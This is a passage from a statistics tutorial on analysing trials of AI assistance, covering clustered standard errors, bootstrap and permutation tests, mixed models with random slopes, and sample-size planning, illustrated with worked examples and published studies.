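coef_test(fit, vcov = "CR2", cluster = d$participant,
          test = "Satterthwaite")
```

Ordinary regression can replace GEE here because the two give the same estimate with an identity link, constant variance and working independence. In Python, setting `cov_type="bias_reduced"` in the statsmodels `fit` call gives Mancl and DeRouen's standard error. The printed p-value still uses the normal distribution, so the analyst has to recalculate it with a *t* distribution.

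### The wild cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap creates many artificial data sets from the real one and measures how much the result varies across them. The simplest kind for clustered data draws whole participants at random, with replacement. This method doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Redrawing participants within each arm of the eight-person trial again gives a standard error of 14.4 points, because the bootstrap also measures distances from the sample's own average.

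The wild cluster bootstrap does better by imitating what would happen if the AI had no effect:

1. Fit the model with the AI's effect set to zero. In the eight-person trial everyone then has an expected score of 6.25.
2. Calculate each participant's residuals.
3. For each participant, toss a coin and either keep all of their residuals or reverse the sign of all of them. This preserves the correlation within participants.
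4. Add these residuals to the expected scores and calculate the effect divided by its standard error.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the result is at least as far from zero as the real one.

With eight participants, there are only 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, so one can try them all. In 44 of them, the result is at least as extreme as in the real data, which gives a p-value of 44/256 ≈ 0.17. Step 4 can use the uncorrected standard error, because the same fault affects both the real result and the artificial ones.

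This is the "restricted" version, because step 1 sets the effect to zero. According to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), which proposes further variants, the unrestricted version generally does not work quite as well. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends almost always running a restricted version for linear regression, at least as a check. It warns that little is known about how well such methods work for logit models. The restricted version can be far too strict when an arm has only one or two participants.

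### Permutation tests

A permutation test relies on the random assignment. If the AI made no difference to anyone, each participant would have had the same score in either arm. With eight participants, there are 70 ways to assign four to the AI. The analyst calculates the gap in scores between the arms for each of these assignments and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

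The eight scores add up to 50, and the assisted participants scored 30 of that. In eight of the 70 assignments the assisted group would have scored 30 or more, and in another eight it would have scored 20 or less. The p-value is 16/70, or 0.23. This R code does the count:

```r
scores <- c(2, 4, 6, 8, 5, 7, 8, 10)
totals <- combn(scores, 4, sum)
mean(abs(totals - 25) >= 5)
```

The p-value from a permutation test is exact for any number of participants and any distribution of scores, provided the analyst reshuffles the treatment assignments in the same way as the researchers randomised them. The analyst must move pairs together if the researchers randomised pairs, and must reshuffle within each participant if they randomised each participant's questions.

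Very small trials have too few possible assignments for a randomisation test to reach significance at the 5% level. With three participants in each arm there are only 20, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four in each arm there are 70, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

The test also assumes that the AI affects nobody, which is stronger than assuming its average effect is zero. Suppose an AI helps some people and hinders others equally, leaving the average unchanged but doubling the standard deviation of participants' scores. If 10 participants have the AI and 40 do not, a permutation test of the difference in averages would be significant about 18% of the time. With 25 in each arm, the rate would be close to 5%. Equal arms therefore give good protection, and dividing the difference by its robust standard error before permuting also helps.

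None of the methods that allow for the small sample finds a significant effect in the eight-person trial.

| Method | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Naive analysis | 10.5 | 0.017 |
| Uncorrected sandwich | 14.4 | 0.08 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | – | 0.17 |
| Kauermann–Carroll, CR2 or *t*-test on averages | 16.6 | 0.18 |
| Fay–Graubard | 17.5 | 0.20 |
| Permutation test | – | 0.23 |
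| Mancl–DeRouen | 19.1 | 0.24 |

For a parallel trial in which everyone answers the same questions, CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom is a reasonable main analysis, with the permutation test as a check. Researchers should make this choice in advance, as with the link function.

### When a few participants supply most of the data

A large number of participants is no protection if a few of them dominate. Suppose 20 people can answer as many questions as they like, and two answer 500 each while the other 18 answer 20 each. If each person's influence is proportional to their number of responses, the effective number of clusters is the squared total divided by the sum of squares:

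1,360² / (2 × 500² + 18 × 20²) ≈ 3.6.

The 20 people provide about as much information on differences between people as three or four would if they contributed equally. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes an extreme case in which one cluster holds half of all observations. The false positive rate then rises with the number of clusters and is close to 50% with 201 clusters.

Having very few people in one arm causes a similar problem. If only one participant has the AI, that arm's average is their own average, so their residuals sum to zero. The sandwich formula therefore counts no sampling error from that arm, and recruiting more people to the other arm doesn't fix this. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

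*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analyses data from people playing the cooperative card game Hanabi with an AI partner. Players can't see their own cards and rely on their partner's hints to decide which ones to play. In the original experiment, researchers randomly drew one of three AI partners for each game. The data contain 15,472 card plays by 228 people, but the contributions were very uneven: two people made 53% of the plays, and the median participant played only two games.

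People's plays failed 14.4% of the time with a partner called Full, which chooses hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34.4% of the time with Outer, which doesn't. The table shows this 20-point difference divided by its standard error, under two formulas.

| Formula for the standard error | All participants | Without the two heaviest players |
|---|---|---|
| Joint: allows for people who played with both partners | −17.5 | −15.9 |
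| Separate: treats the two groups as different people | −6.3 | −14.9 |

The separate formula calculates a standard error for each partner and combines them as if nobody had played with both. But 69 of the 182 people who played with either partner had played with both, and they made 88% of the plays. If a skilled heavy player lowers the average failure rate by 2 points with each partner, the difference between partners doesn't change. That player therefore adds (2 − 2)² = 0 to the estimated variance under the joint formula, but 2² + 2² = 8 under the separate formula. With the two heaviest players included, the separate formula gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 under the joint formula.

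The joint formula is correct here, but a t-statistic of −17.5 still overstates the certainty. Fukushima and colleagues estimate the effective number of clusters at 2.9 by applying the same squared-total formula to each participant's squared contribution to the error. The two heaviest players account for 73% of the variance. Recalculating the standard error by leaving out one participant at a time changes the t-statistic to −13.5. Even with two degrees of freedom, that would give a p-value of about 0.005, so the difference between Full and Outer is hard to attribute to chance.

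The effective number of participants depends on the observed residuals as well as on how much each person played. Even in a large trial with equal contributions and normally distributed scores, it would be about a third of the actual number of participants. A value of 2.9 from 182 people is far below that.

The comparison between Full and the third partner, Intentional, which also chooses hints by reasoning about intentions, is much less certain. Plays failed 3.3 percentage points less often with Full, and a bootstrap that resampled participants gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 6.2 for this reduction. But the effective number of clusters was only 1.7, and the interval included zero without the two most active players.

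The paper's main measure compares actual failures with the number predicted from the literal content of the hints. On this measure, the order of these two partners depended on the weighting. Full was 3.9 points ahead when every play counted equally. Among people who had played with both, it was 3.4 points behind when each person counted equally, though the confidence interval included zero. Fukushima and colleagues therefore do not rank the two.

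## Participant averages and mixed models as alternatives to GEE

In the eight-person trial, an ordinary *t*-test on participants' average scores gave the same standard error as CR2, 16.6 percentage points. This test is enough for many trials. Researchers can use mixed models to answer questions they can't answer with a *t*-test, but leaving out one term can make the standard errors much too small. This probably happened in a secondary analysis of a trial with 106 paid freelancers.

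### One score per participant

The analyst averages each participant's responses and compares these averages between the two arms with a *t*-test. Each average comes from a different person, so the averages are independent, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the intraclass correlation.

In the 100-person trial, with an intraclass correlation of 0.10, each participant's average has a variance of about (0.24 / 20) × 2.9 = 0.0348, or a standard deviation of 19 points. The standard error of the gain is √(0.0348 / 50 + 0.0348 / 50) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points, the same as in the design-effect calculation.

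Asking each participant more questions still helps when the analysis reduces 2,000 responses to 100 averages, because each average is less affected by chance. With five questions each instead of 20, the standard deviation of the averages would rise to 26 points.

This analysis loses nothing if researchers randomise participants, everyone answers the same number of questions, and the estimand is a difference in average scores. GEE with an independence or exchangeable working correlation then gives the same estimate. Welch's version of the *t*-test, the default in R, also allows the two arms to have different variances:

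```r
avg <- aggregate(correct ~ participant + ai, data = d, FUN = mean)
t.test(correct ~ ai, data = avg)
```

If participants answer different numbers of questions, a *t*-test on participant averages gives someone who answered two the same weight as someone who answered 38. Equal weighting is right when the estimand counts participants equally, but it loses some precision when the number of questions is unrelated to ability and to the AI's effect. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, if half the participants answer ten questions and half answer 30, the standard error is only about 2% larger than with the best weights. If half answer two and half answer 38, it is 29% larger.

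When each participant works both with and without the AI, the analyst subtracts each person's average without the AI from their average with it, then tests whether the mean difference is zero. In the earlier example, the AI helped half of all people by 15 points and hindered the other half by 15. The 100 participants' differences would have a standard deviation of about 25.6 points, so the standard error is 25.6 / √100 ≈ 2.6 points. This standard error already accounts for variation in how much the AI helps each person, because that variation increases the standard deviation of the differences.

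### Random intercepts and random slopes

A mixed model keeps every response and describes how participants differ. For participant *i* and question *j*, a simple one is

*Y*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + *u*ᵢ + (β₁ + *s*ᵢ)*x*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 with the AI and 0 without it, as before.

- β₀ and β₁ are fixed effects: the average score without the AI and the average benefit.
- *u*ᵢ is a random intercept, the amount by which this participant's unassisted score differs from the average.
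- *s*ᵢ is a random slope, the amount by which this participant's benefit differs from the average.
- *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever variation remains in the single response.

If β₀ is 60 points and β₁ is 5, a participant with *u*ᵢ = 10 and *s*ᵢ = −8 would average 70 without the AI and 67 with it.

The software estimates how much intercepts and slopes vary across people, and whether they are correlated. They would be correlated if, for example, the AI helped weaker participants most. The usual model assumes that the intercepts and slopes are normally distributed and that the remaining errors are independent and have the same variance.

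A model with only a random intercept assumes the same correlation between any two responses from a participant, as GEE does with an exchangeable working correlation. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study with four drives per participant, checked this assumption by refitting its models with a random slope.

In a parallel trial, each participant stays in one arm, so the data contain no information about how the benefit varies from person to person, and a mixed model needs only a random intercept for each participant. For the eight-person trial, this model gives a gain of 25 points with a standard error of 16.6, the same as the *t*-test, provided the software uses restricted maximum likelihood, the default in the R package lme4. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives a standard error of 14.4 points, which is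 too small for the same reason as the uncorrected sandwich standard error.

When participants work in both conditions, the choice matters. In lme4, the two models are:

```r
lmer(correct ~ ai + (1 | participant), data = d)       # intercept only
lmer(correct ~ ai + (1 + ai | participant), data = d)  # intercept and slope
```

### Why a missing slope makes an effect look too certain

A random intercept removes differences in ability from the comparison, which usually makes it more precise. Leaving the intercept out can hide real effects. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) compared search methods on the same queries but fitted a mixed model with no term for the query. Differences between queries therefore inflated the standard errors, and on one document collection the model detected only the largest effect.

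Omitting a random slope causes the opposite problem. When the benefit of AI assistance varies between people, the estimate depends partly on who took part. A model with only random intercepts treats this variation as noise between responses, which would average out over many questions, so it understates the uncertainty in the estimate.

In the example with benefits of 15 and −15 points, the true standard error is 2.6 points. The random-intercept model gives an estimate of about 2.1, lower than the naive estimate of 2.2, because it removes differences in ability but doesn't allow for differences in benefit. Its false-positive rate is about 11%, compared with 9% for the naive test, and rises to about 30% with 50 questions in each condition instead of ten.

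*Conclusions beyond support* (Schielzeth and Forstmeier, 2008) warned biologists that random intercepts do not deal with every kind of pseudoreplication, contrary to a widespread belief. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) measured false positive rates in simulated language experiments with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items, such as words. When each item appeared in both conditions, models with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. Models that also let the effect vary between participants and between items did so about 6% of the time. The simulated effects varied a great deal, so the problem would often be milder in an AI trial.

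The same problem arises when a trial measures participants before and after some help to test whether one arm improved more. Each participant is in only one arm but is measured at both times, and some people improve more than others whichever arm they are in. The model therefore needs a random slope for time. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated this design with 24 participants.

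| Responses per participant at each time | Random intercept only | With a random slope for time | Participant-level analysis of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 | 27% | 6% | 5% |
| 16 | 40% | 6% | 5% |

These are false-positive rates for a test at the 5% level. The analysis of variance in the last column is equivalent here to a *t*-test on each participant's average change. Adjusted for false positives, its power was about the same as the full mixed model's.

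The same pattern appears in real data. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable*, tested 30 relationships in survey data from 28 countries, such as whether the link between education and fear of crime depends on a country's level of development. Adding the random slope reduced the *t*-statistics by 42% on average. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which studied AI models rather than people, one standard error grew from 0.143 to 0.217 when the analysis allowed effects to vary between models and between model families.

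### How many slopes to include

Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" model, which includes every random intercept and slope the design calls for. Critics object that such models often can't be fitted and that they lose power.

Software fits a mixed model by searching for the parameter values that best explain the data. Sometimes the search fails to converge, meaning it stops without finding a solution. It can also end in a singular fit, where the software estimates, for example, that a variance is exactly zero or that two random effects are perfectly correlated. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, argue that the usual cause is a model too complex for the data. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 participants, 32 items and three two-level factors. The maximal model had 72 random-effect variances and correlations to estimate. A much simpler model, with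 intercepts for participants and items and a single slope, fitted about as well and led to the same conclusions about the experiment.

*Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) doubts that a failure to converge means the random effects are wrong. It also lists researchers' responses to the convergence warning, including ignoring it and deleting slopes at random until it disappears.

*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) simulated experiments with 50 participants and 20 items, where the effect was the same for every participant and item. The maximal model detected the effect 36.4% of the time and the intercept-only model 45.5%. The paper recommends starting with the maximal model and removing terms that the data don't support, using a threshold of p = 0.2 rather than 0.05.

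Heisig and Schaeffer's simulations give a reason to be cautious about this advice. Standard tests sometimes supported dropping a slope even when dropping it made the results look more certain than they were. A small trial may have too little data to detect variation that matters.

A trial of AI assistance usually needs only one participant slope for its main comparison, so much of this dispute doesn't apply. In Matuschek and colleagues' simulation, a model with a slope for participants but none for items had 42.7% power. An unnecessary participant slope therefore reduced power by about 3 percentage points, which is a reasonable loss to accept for protection against false-positive rates of 20% or more.

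If the model doesn't converge, the analyst can first remove the correlation between intercepts and slopes. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, this made almost no difference to false positives when the analysis used likelihood-ratio tests. The slope for the effect of interest should be removed last. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants across many laboratories, set the order for removing terms in advance. If the model still fails, a *t*-test on participants' differences avoids the problem because it doesn't require iterative fitting.

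### Average and participant-specific odds ratios

For right-or-wrong answers, analysts often use a mixed model with a logit link:

log(odds of a right answer) = β₀ + *u*ᵢ + β₁*x*ᵢⱼ.

Here β₁ is the change in one participant's log-odds of success, with *u*ᵢ held fixed. GEE with a logit link estimates the change in the log-odds of the average success rate. The two numbers differ even when the AI has the same effect on everyone's odds.

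The population of strong and weak people from earlier shows why. Suppose an AI multiplies everyone's odds by 1.65.

| | Without the AI | With the AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong people | 80% | 86.8% | 1.65 |
| Weak people | 40% | 52.4% | 1.65 |
| Average | 60% | 69.6% | 1.53 |

The odds ratio calculated from average percentages is lower than each person's odds ratio, because odds are not proportional to percentages. *Age, period, and cohort analysis of regular dental care behavior and edentulism* uses the common names for the two approaches, "population-averaged" and "subject-specific".

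When random intercepts follow a normal distribution, a standard approximation converts one to the other:

average log-odds ratio ≈ participant-specific log-odds ratio / √(1 + 0.346 × variance of the intercepts).

With a random-intercept variance of 1, a participant-specific odds ratio of 1.65 corresponds to an average odds ratio of about 1.54 (log 1.65 = 0.501, 0.501/√1.346 ≈ 0.432, and exp 0.432 ≈ 1.54). With a variance of 4, the average odds ratio would be only about 1.38. A variance of 1 is realistic for a quiz. It means that if a typical participant gets 60% right, someone one standard deviation above them gets 80% and someone one standard deviation below gets 36%.

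The standard error shrinks in roughly the same proportion as the estimate, so the p-value hardly changes. But a reader who compares an odds ratio of 1.65 from one trial with 1.54 from another may mistakenly attribute the difference to the AIs when it comes only from the methods of analysis.

The average odds ratio describes how a population's success rate changes if everybody gets the AI, while the participant-specific odds ratio describes how one person's odds change. In a parallel trial, no participant works both with and without the AI, so the participant-specific ratio depends heavily on the assumed distribution of ability. Differences in percentage points avoid the discrepancy between the two ratios. The gain is 6.8 points for strong participants and 12.4 for weak ones, and the average of these gains, 9.6, is also the change in the average success rate.

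### A trial with 106 freelancers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether AI-written research guidance helps people check an AI's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, in two waves, and randomly assigned them to an intervention or a control group. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants earned at least $840 for the full set.

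For each question, participants first stated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. The intervention group also saw a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using generative AI, and gave a final probability.

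One outcome was how much the log-odds that participants gave the right answer rose between their first and final probabilities. An increase of 1 would take someone from 50% to 73%. The two pre-registered analyses gave different impressions.

| Analysis of the improvement in log-odds | Difference (guidance minus control) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*-test on participants' average improvement | −0.17 | about 0.094 | 0.09 |
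| Mixed model | −0.16 | 0.060 | 0.010 |

The first standard error follows from the published standard deviations. The guidance group improved by 1.00 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46, and the control group by 1.17, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Assuming 53 people in each arm,

√(0.46² / 53 + 0.51² / 53) ≈ 0.094.

The ratio −0.17 / 0.094 gives a p-value of about 0.07. Rounding in the published averages can account for the difference from the reported 0.09.

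The mixed model had random intercepts for participants, topics and questions, but its published formula contains no participant slope for time, so it assumes that everyone in a group has the same underlying improvement. A rough calculation suggests that this assumption is wrong. The model covered 97 people, because nine had not answered questions about their background, and they gave 97 × 48 × 2 = 9,312 probabilities at the two times, or about 2,328 for each combination of group and time. If the remaining errors are independent with variance σ², the standard error of the difference in improvement is √(4σ² / 2,328), which equals 0.060 only if σ² is about 2.1.

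If everyone in a group truly improved by the same amount, that variance would give participants' average improvements a standard deviation of √(2 × 2.1 / 48) ≈ 0.30. The published standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.51, which suggests that underlying improvement varied between people, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4.

The missing slope is therefore the most likely explanation for the smaller standard error, but this is an inference from published summaries. The nine missing people do not explain it, because a version of the model with all 106 gave the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could test the slope explanation by adding the slope and refitting the model. With a standard error of 0.094, the mixed model's estimate of −0.16 would have a p-value of about 0.09, in line with the *t*-test. If 0.094 is right, a test that uses 0.060 would report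 a difference about 21% of the time when there is none.

Recchia and colleagues also used the mixed model to compare probabilities just before and after the online research. The guidance group again improved less, by 0.21 (p < 0.001). This model apparently omits the same slope. If its standard error is too small by the same factor, the corrected p-value would be about 0.02, so the difference might still be statistically significant.

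Recchia and colleagues based their main conclusion, that the guidance brought no overall benefit, on the *t*-tests, which were the primary analyses. Mean accuracy was 73% in the guidance group and 74% in the control group, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 points. The standard error of the difference is √(6² / 53 + 4² / 53) ≈ 1.0 point, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the guidance runs from about −3 to +1 points. The trial was designed to detect a gain of about 8 points, and this interval excludes gains of more than about 1 point. A smaller or noisier trial might also have found no significant difference, but without ruling out an 8-point gain.

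Accuracy shows almost no clustering by participant. Treating the 5,088 answers as independent would give a standard error of about 1.2 points, slightly larger than the correct one. The clustering is probably weak because most participants followed the AI on most questions, and anyone who always followed it would score exactly 75%. Participants seem to have differed more in how far they moved their stated probabilities. The intraclass correlation can therefore be near zero for one outcome and substantial for another in the same trial.

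The null result applies to this particular guidance, which came from a 2023 model. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better guidance from a newer model might work.

### Choosing between the three methods

Hubbard and colleagues argued in *To GEE or Not to GEE* (2010), a paper on neighbourhoods and health, that mixed models rely on assumptions about the data that researchers cannot verify, and that GEE gives a more useful approximation of the truth. Subramanian and O'Malley replied that comparing the two is futile because they answer different questions. McNeish, Stapleton and Silverman (2017), in *On the Unnecessary Ubiquity of Hierarchical Linear Modeling*, made a related point to psychologists, who often use mixed models even when their question is not about how people vary.

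For a trial meant to estimate only the average effect, the critics of mixed models have the stronger case. GEE's robust standard error allows for differences in how much participants benefit, even if the analyst hasn't anticipated them, whereas a mixed model does so only if it includes the right random slope. GEE can also include predictors that change from question to question, which an analysis of one average per participant cannot.

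The extra assumptions of mixed models are justified when the variation between participants or questions matters. Suppose an AI raises scores by 5 points on average, and the benefit is normally distributed across people with a standard deviation of 10. About 31% of people then do worse with the AI. A *t*-test or GEE estimates the average benefit but not the share of people who do worse. Estimating that share requires participants who work both with and without the AI, and enough answers from each to separate real differences in benefit from luck. Mixed models can also include random effects for questions, which matter if the conclusions are meant to apply to questions outside the trial.

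| Trial or question | Suitable main analysis |
|---|---|
| Participants randomised, same number of questions each | *t*-test on participants' averages |
| Participants randomised, different numbers of questions | GEE with weights that match the estimand, or a *t*-test if participants should count equally |
| Each participant works both with and without the AI | *t*-test on participants' differences, or a mixed model with a random slope for the AI |
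| Two arms, each measured before and after | *t*-test on participants' changes, or a mixed model with a random slope for time |
| Effect on the population's odds of success | GEE with a logit link |
| How much the benefit varies between people | Mixed model with a random slope for the AI |

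## How many participants and how many questions

The hypothetical trial of 100 people could not show whether a gain of 5 percentage points was real, and the researchers could have worked this out before recruiting anyone. A trial's power is the chance that it gives a statistically significant result when the true effect has a particular size. If the AI really raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, a trial with 50 participants per arm, 20 questions each and an intraclass correlation of 0.10 has a power of about 27%.

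### The sample-size formula

Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%. For a test at the 5% level, the true gain then has to be about 2.80 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 ensure that the estimate clears that threshold in 80% of trials. Solving for the number of participants gives

participants per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC] / (*m* × gain²).

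Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected success rates in the two arms, and *m* is the number of questions per participant. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values. The expression in the second pair of square brackets is the design effect.

To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, each arm would need 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,468 independent responses. If each participant answers 20 questions and the design effect is 2.9, each arm needs 1,468 × 2.9 / 20 ≈ 213 participants.

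| Questions per participant | Design effect | Participants per arm | Responses per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 411 | 2,055 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 279 | 2,790 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 213 | 4,260 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 173 | 8,650 |
| No limit | – | 147 | – |

A researcher who forgot the design effect would divide 1,468 by 20 and recruit 74 people per arm. A correct analysis of that trial would have only 38% power.

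The number of participants needed never falls below 147 because the design effect divided by *m* equals ICC + (1 − ICC) / *m*, and extra questions shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited questions, which would reveal every participant's ability exactly, the two arms would still contain different people. As *m* grows, the number needed therefore approaches 1,468 × 0.10 ≈ 147.

Measuring participants' ability beforehand lowers this floor. If scores on an unassisted pre-test explain half of the variation between participants, and the analysis adjusts for them, a trial with 20 questions needs about 140 people per arm instead of 213. Randomising questions within participants reduces the number further. If everyone has the AI on ten of 20 questions and benefits equally, the trial needs about 132 people in total, compared with 426 for two separate arms. If the benefit varies between people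 with a standard deviation of 15 points, the total rises to about 203. However, randomising within participants risks carryover and estimating a different effect.

The cheapest number of questions depends on the fixed cost of each participant, such as time spent on instructions, relative to the cost of one more question:

best *m* = √(fixed cost / cost per question × (1 − ICC) / ICC).

In the Prolific experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial, 18 on follow-up tests and about seven on each question. The tutorial and tests together took as long as about five questions. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the best number of questions per participant would be √(5 × 9) ≈ 7, and the researchers asked four.

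*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. This multiplies the required sample by about 1.7, from 213 people per arm to 361. It also warns that testing whether the effect differs between subgroups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times as many people as testing the overall effect, because each subgroup's effect is estimated from only half of the participants and the analyst then subtracts one noisy estimate from the other.

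Without earlier results, the same guidelines suggest planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. That advice is ambiguous when each participant answers many questions, because longer quizzes give less noisy average scores, which makes the same gain larger in standard deviations. A gain of 5 percentage points is 0.20 standard deviations of participants' average scores with five questions each, 0.27 with 20 and 0.30 with 50. It is therefore safer to plan in percentage points.

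### Guessing the intraclass correlation

The formula requires an intraclass correlation before the trial has produced any data. Past trials of similar tasks are the obvious source. If they do not report the correlation, one can estimate it from the standard deviation (SD) of participants' average scores:

ICC ≈ (*m* × SD² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] − 1) / (*m* − 1).

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 106 freelancers, who all saw GPT-4's answers, and also had ten people answer the same 48 questions without any AI. These ten averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.05, though with so few people anything from about 0.01 to 0.23 is plausible. Among the freelancers, the correlation was close to zero. The two arms of a trial comparing assisted with unassisted people may therefore have quite different correlations, in which case each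 arm needs its own design effect.

Guesses about how much participants' scores will vary can be far off. Recchia and colleagues calculated by simulation that 106 participants would give them 90% power to detect a difference of four correct answers out of 48. With 53 people per arm, that implies an expected standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The actual standard deviations in the two arms were 6 and 4 points, so the trial was much more precise than planned.

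A pilot may give only a rough idea of how many participants the main trial needs. Suppose 20 people answer 20 questions each and the estimated correlation is 0.10. Its standard error is about 0.04, so values from roughly 0.015 to 0.185 remain plausible. Across that range, the required sample size for the main trial runs from 94 to 331 people per arm.

It is better to plan for a range of correlations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) set a target of 250 physicians after checking that power would exceed 80% for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4, if the odds ratio was at least 1.8. Asking fewer questions also reduces the effect of a wrong guess about the correlation. If it turns out to be 0.20 instead of 0.10, the required number of participants rises by 29% with five questions each, but by 83%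 with 50.

### Questions are a sample too

All these calculations, like the sandwich formula, treat the questions as fixed. But researchers usually want to know about questions of that kind in general, and the AI may help more with some questions than with others.

Suppose AI assistance raises scores by 25 points on half of the questions that could be asked and lowers them by 15 on the other half. The average gain is 5 points, and the standard deviation of the gain across questions is 20. A trial with 20 randomly chosen questions may include 12 where the AI helps, or only eight. This variation contributes a standard error of 20 / √20 ≈ 4.5 points to the estimated average gain. Recruiting more participants does not reduce this error, because they all answer the same 20 questions.

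In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing people on a sample of words and drawing conclusions about language in general, using statistical tests that allowed only for the sampling of people. Clark proposed statistics that allowed for both samples, and for a time the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected authors to report one of them. In the most extreme cases simulated by Forster and Dickinson in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for only one of the two samples gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should.

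DeBruine and Barr (2021) give an example in which researchers test whether people born on even-numbered days have more trustworthy faces than people born on odd-numbered days. They show 100 raters one face of each kind. One face will almost certainly look more trustworthy than the other, and with enough raters the difference will be statistically significant, even though birthdays have nothing to do with it.

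Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive the standard error for many designs of this kind. When each participant is in one arm and everyone answers the same questions, the variance of the estimated gain has three parts:

- differences between participants, divided by the number of participants
- leftover variation in single responses, divided by the number of responses
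- variation in the AI's benefit between questions, divided by the number of questions alone.

Differences in difficulty between questions again cancel.

The table applies this to the invented trial with 20 questions. The last column shows how often an analysis that accounts only for variation between participants would find a significant effect if the AI's benefit varied from question to question but averaged zero over all such questions.

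| Participants per arm | Standard error for the same questions (points) | Standard error for new questions too (points) | False-positive rate for questions in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 21% |
| 213 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 72% |
| No limit | 0 | 4.5 | 100% |

Adding more participants makes the problem worse, because the AI will nearly always have some average effect on 20 particular questions, and a trial with enough participants will detect it.

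The number of questions also limits power. With 20 questions and unlimited participants, a correct test of the effect on questions in general would detect the 5-point gain less than 20% of the time. Reaching 80% would take at least 126 questions. Judd and colleagues find that many researchers expect enough participants to guarantee adequate power, and tend to use far fewer items than participants. They cite a review of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people to judge. When the samples of participants and items differ greatly in size and contribute similar amounts of variation, enlarging the smaller one usually raises power more.

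Participants can answer different questions. In one of Judd and colleagues' examples, 30 people give 15 responses each. The study covers 15 items if everyone sees the same ones, 45 if three groups each get a separate set, and 450 if every person gets different items. In the invented trial, drawing each participant's 20 questions from a pool of 400 would cut the standard error due to the choice of questions from 4.5 points to about 1. Both arms should use the same pool, so that neither gets easier questions on average. The main drawback is having to write and check 400 questions.

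### Crossed random effects and two-way clustering

In most trials, each participant answers many questions and each question goes to many participants. Statisticians call such a structure crossed. A mixed model can give both participants and questions their own random deviations:

```r
lmer(correct ~ ai + (1 | participant) + (1 + ai | question), data = d)
```

The term `(1 + ai | question)` lets both difficulty and the benefit of the AI vary between questions. With only `(1 | question)`, the standard error leaves out the variation in benefit between questions, just as omitting a participant slope leaves out the variation in benefit between participants. Adding participants can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation between questions.

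Judd and colleagues warn against another mistake they have seen in published work, which is treating questions as nested within participants, as if everyone had answered different ones. When participants share questions, this amounts to ignoring the variation between questions.

Two-way clustering extends the cluster-robust standard error in the same direction. The analyst calculates the variance of the gain three times: with participants as clusters, with questions as clusters, and with every response on its own. Adding the first two results counts the variation in single responses twice, so the analyst subtracts the third. In the trial with 50 people per arm and 20 questions, measured in squared percentage points, this gives approximately

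13.6 + 24.2 − 4.7 = 33.1,

or a standard error of 5.8 points, as in the table. In R, the `vcovCL` function in the sandwich package does this calculation if the analyst names both columns. Twenty questions are few clusters, however, so the warnings about small numbers of participants apply to questions too. With six or ten questions, neither method can measure the variation between them well.

GEE clustered by participant gives 3.7 points for the same trial. It estimates uncertainty by comparing participants, who all answered the same questions, so it can't measure how the result would have changed with different questions. The 3.7 points are correct for a claim about those 20 questions.

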